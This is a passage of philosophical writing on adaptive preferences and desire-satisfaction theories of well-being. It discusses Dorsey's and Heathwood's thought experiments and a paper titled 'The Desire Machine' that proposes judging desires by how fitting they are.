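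Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, although he accepts that Faith would be just as well off afterwards. He argues that an action can't create its own justification. A pilot's career would become good for Faith only if she took the pill, so the prospect of that career can't be a reason for taking it. She already values being an astronaut, whichever option she chooses, so that can be a reason for taking the tests.

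Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, finds it hard to see how prudence could favour one option if both would leave Faith equally well off. He feels some of the pull of Dorsey's verdict, but points out that someone who shares it needn't separate prudence from well-being. On the forecast view that Sidgwick described, a person's future good depends on what she would desire *now*. Since Faith now prefers to be an astronaut, that future would be better for her. (This view is less appealing in Asha's case, because it would judge her future by preferences that she formed at home.)

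Heathwood thinks Dorsey's verdict is mistaken, though, and that three features of the example make it tempting. First, the example involves a mind-altering pill, and people dislike such pills. Second, Faith's desire is an old one, and some philosophers, including Dorsey, think we have reason to satisfy even our past desires. Third, being an astronaut seems the greater achievement, but a purely subjective theory shouldn't take that into account.

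In a version of the case without the pill, he supposes that Faith would come to prefer staying a pilot if she thought about her decision a little longer. She already has all the relevant information and can imagine both careers fully, so thinking longer wouldn't correct any mistake. A pilot's life would just start to appeal to her. If taking the pill is imprudent, thinking longer should be imprudent for the same reason, which is hard to believe.

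His example of Riesen removes the other two features. Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey, and has never had a view about house colours. After imagining both, he prefers white, but a bit more thought would lead him to prefer grey. He will always be happy with whichever he picks. Heathwood thinks it makes no difference to Riesen's interests whether he chooses white now or keeps thinking and chooses grey. But Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he ought to choose white at once.

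Dorsey could reply that a preference for white paint formed a few minutes earlier isn't much of a value. Faith has organised years of her life around becoming an astronaut, and his theory gives extra weight to such projects. So her abandoning the project may matter even if Riesen's change of mind doesn't.

Heathwood's last case is more difficult for Dorsey. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He lives in cold Fargo, North Dakota, and will stay there for the rest of his life. He doesn't now care about the weather, or even about whether he will later like the weather he gets. He should plainly take the drug that will make him like the cold. But he will value living in a cold climate only if he takes that drug, so by Dorsey's principle the fact that he will value it can't be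 a reason to take the drug.

A weaker principle might handle all three people. It would let an action create reasons in its own favour unless the new values replace something the person already cares about. Steven doesn't care what the weather is like, so he can take the drug that suits Fargo. Faith would lose an ambition that matters to her, so she has a reason to refuse the pill, and Riesen has at most a very slight reason to stop thinking. The principle would also fit the case of the girl who cried when she had to leave school, since the village replaced a desire she already had. But it would not rule out a village teaching girls to love housework before they were old enough to want anything else.

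Heathwood's own conclusion also does not imply that all adaptation is harmless. Faith's pill gives her an equally strong desire for something she will have, but the fox who stops wanting grapes gets nothing to enjoy in their place.

### Wanting everything that happens

The undated paper *The Desire Machine* takes Faith's pill to its limit by imagining surgeons who make people want everything that actually happens. The patients feel no frustration, but they also lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy. This resembles the unlimited adaptation that Elster described in his preface, and most people would think it a disaster for the patients. Yet if well-being consists in satisfied desires, the operation seems advisable.

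The desire machine is a counterpart to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which gives people the experience of whatever they want without any of it really happening. Nozick's machine is a problem for the view that only pleasure is good for people. Desire-based theories avoid this problem easily, because most people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The same response doesn't work for the desire machine, because its patients really do get what they want.

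According to *The Desire Machine*, desire-based theories have trouble explaining when a change of desire is good. If we judge the change by the person's old desires, almost any loss of desire looks like a mistake, even a child's loss of the wish to be an astronaut, because people tend not to pursue what they have stopped wanting. If we judge it by the new desires, it seems better to acquire a desire for woodworking than a desire to go to Mars, because woodworking is easier to arrange. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire are those that the world has already satisfied.

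Requiring a person's desires to change in small steps that fit with what she already wants would rule out the operation, but another coherence requirement favours adaptation. *The Desire Machine* lists some plausible rules of coherence, such as wanting the means to one's ends and not wanting what one knows to be impossible. Under the second rule, a fox who knows that he can't reach the grapes should stop wanting them.

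The paper makes three objections to relying on coherence:

- When people make their beliefs coherent, observation keeps supplying new information about the world. It is unclear what would do this for desires. Dorsey has suggested judgements based on actually living a life, but each person lives only one, and the machine's patients would judge theirs to be excellent.
- Coherence permits too much and too little. Someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. But an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, and nobody thinks she should have kept the old ones.
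- At most, coherence shows that a person shouldn't enter the machine. It doesn't show that her life would go worse inside it, because more of her desires would be satisfied there.

The third objection also applies to Dorsey's verdict on Faith, since he holds that she should refuse something that would leave her no worse off. A further difficulty is that a machine that changed one or two desires a month, each in a way that fitted with the rest, could produce the same lethargic patient after twenty years without breaking a rule of coherence.

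*The Desire Machine* therefore proposes that desires, like fears, can be *fitting* or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object could harm the person who fears it, and a desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to someone's well-being. Suppose a woman would have 40 satisfied desires outside the machine and 100 inside, all equally strong. Outside, each has a fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 32. Inside, they include desires for injustice and for doing nothing, and their average fittingness is only 0.2, for a total of 20, so she should stay outside. But if the average inside were higher than 0.32, she would do better to go in, so on this proposal she should stay out only if the desires she would have inside are unfitting enough.

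The paper describes this as a partial departure from pure subjectivism, because what is worth wanting can still differ from one individual to another. Dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. The original difficulty then recurs, because we need to know whether Asha's upbringing can make a life without study suitable for her in the way a dog's nature makes dog food suitable for it. If it can, adaptation influences both her desires and the standard for judging them. If it can't, the theory needs an account of what is worth wanting that doesn't depend on her history, and most of the disagreement between subjectivists and objectivists would be about that account.

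Whichever answer we give, the fittingness view doesn't make adaptation itself a fault. It implies that a more selective machine, which made people want only the parts of their lives worth wanting, would leave them better off, even though it too would change their desires to suit the world. Faith's pill is rather like that machine. If flying aeroplanes is about as worth wanting as going into space, she would lose little or nothing by taking it.
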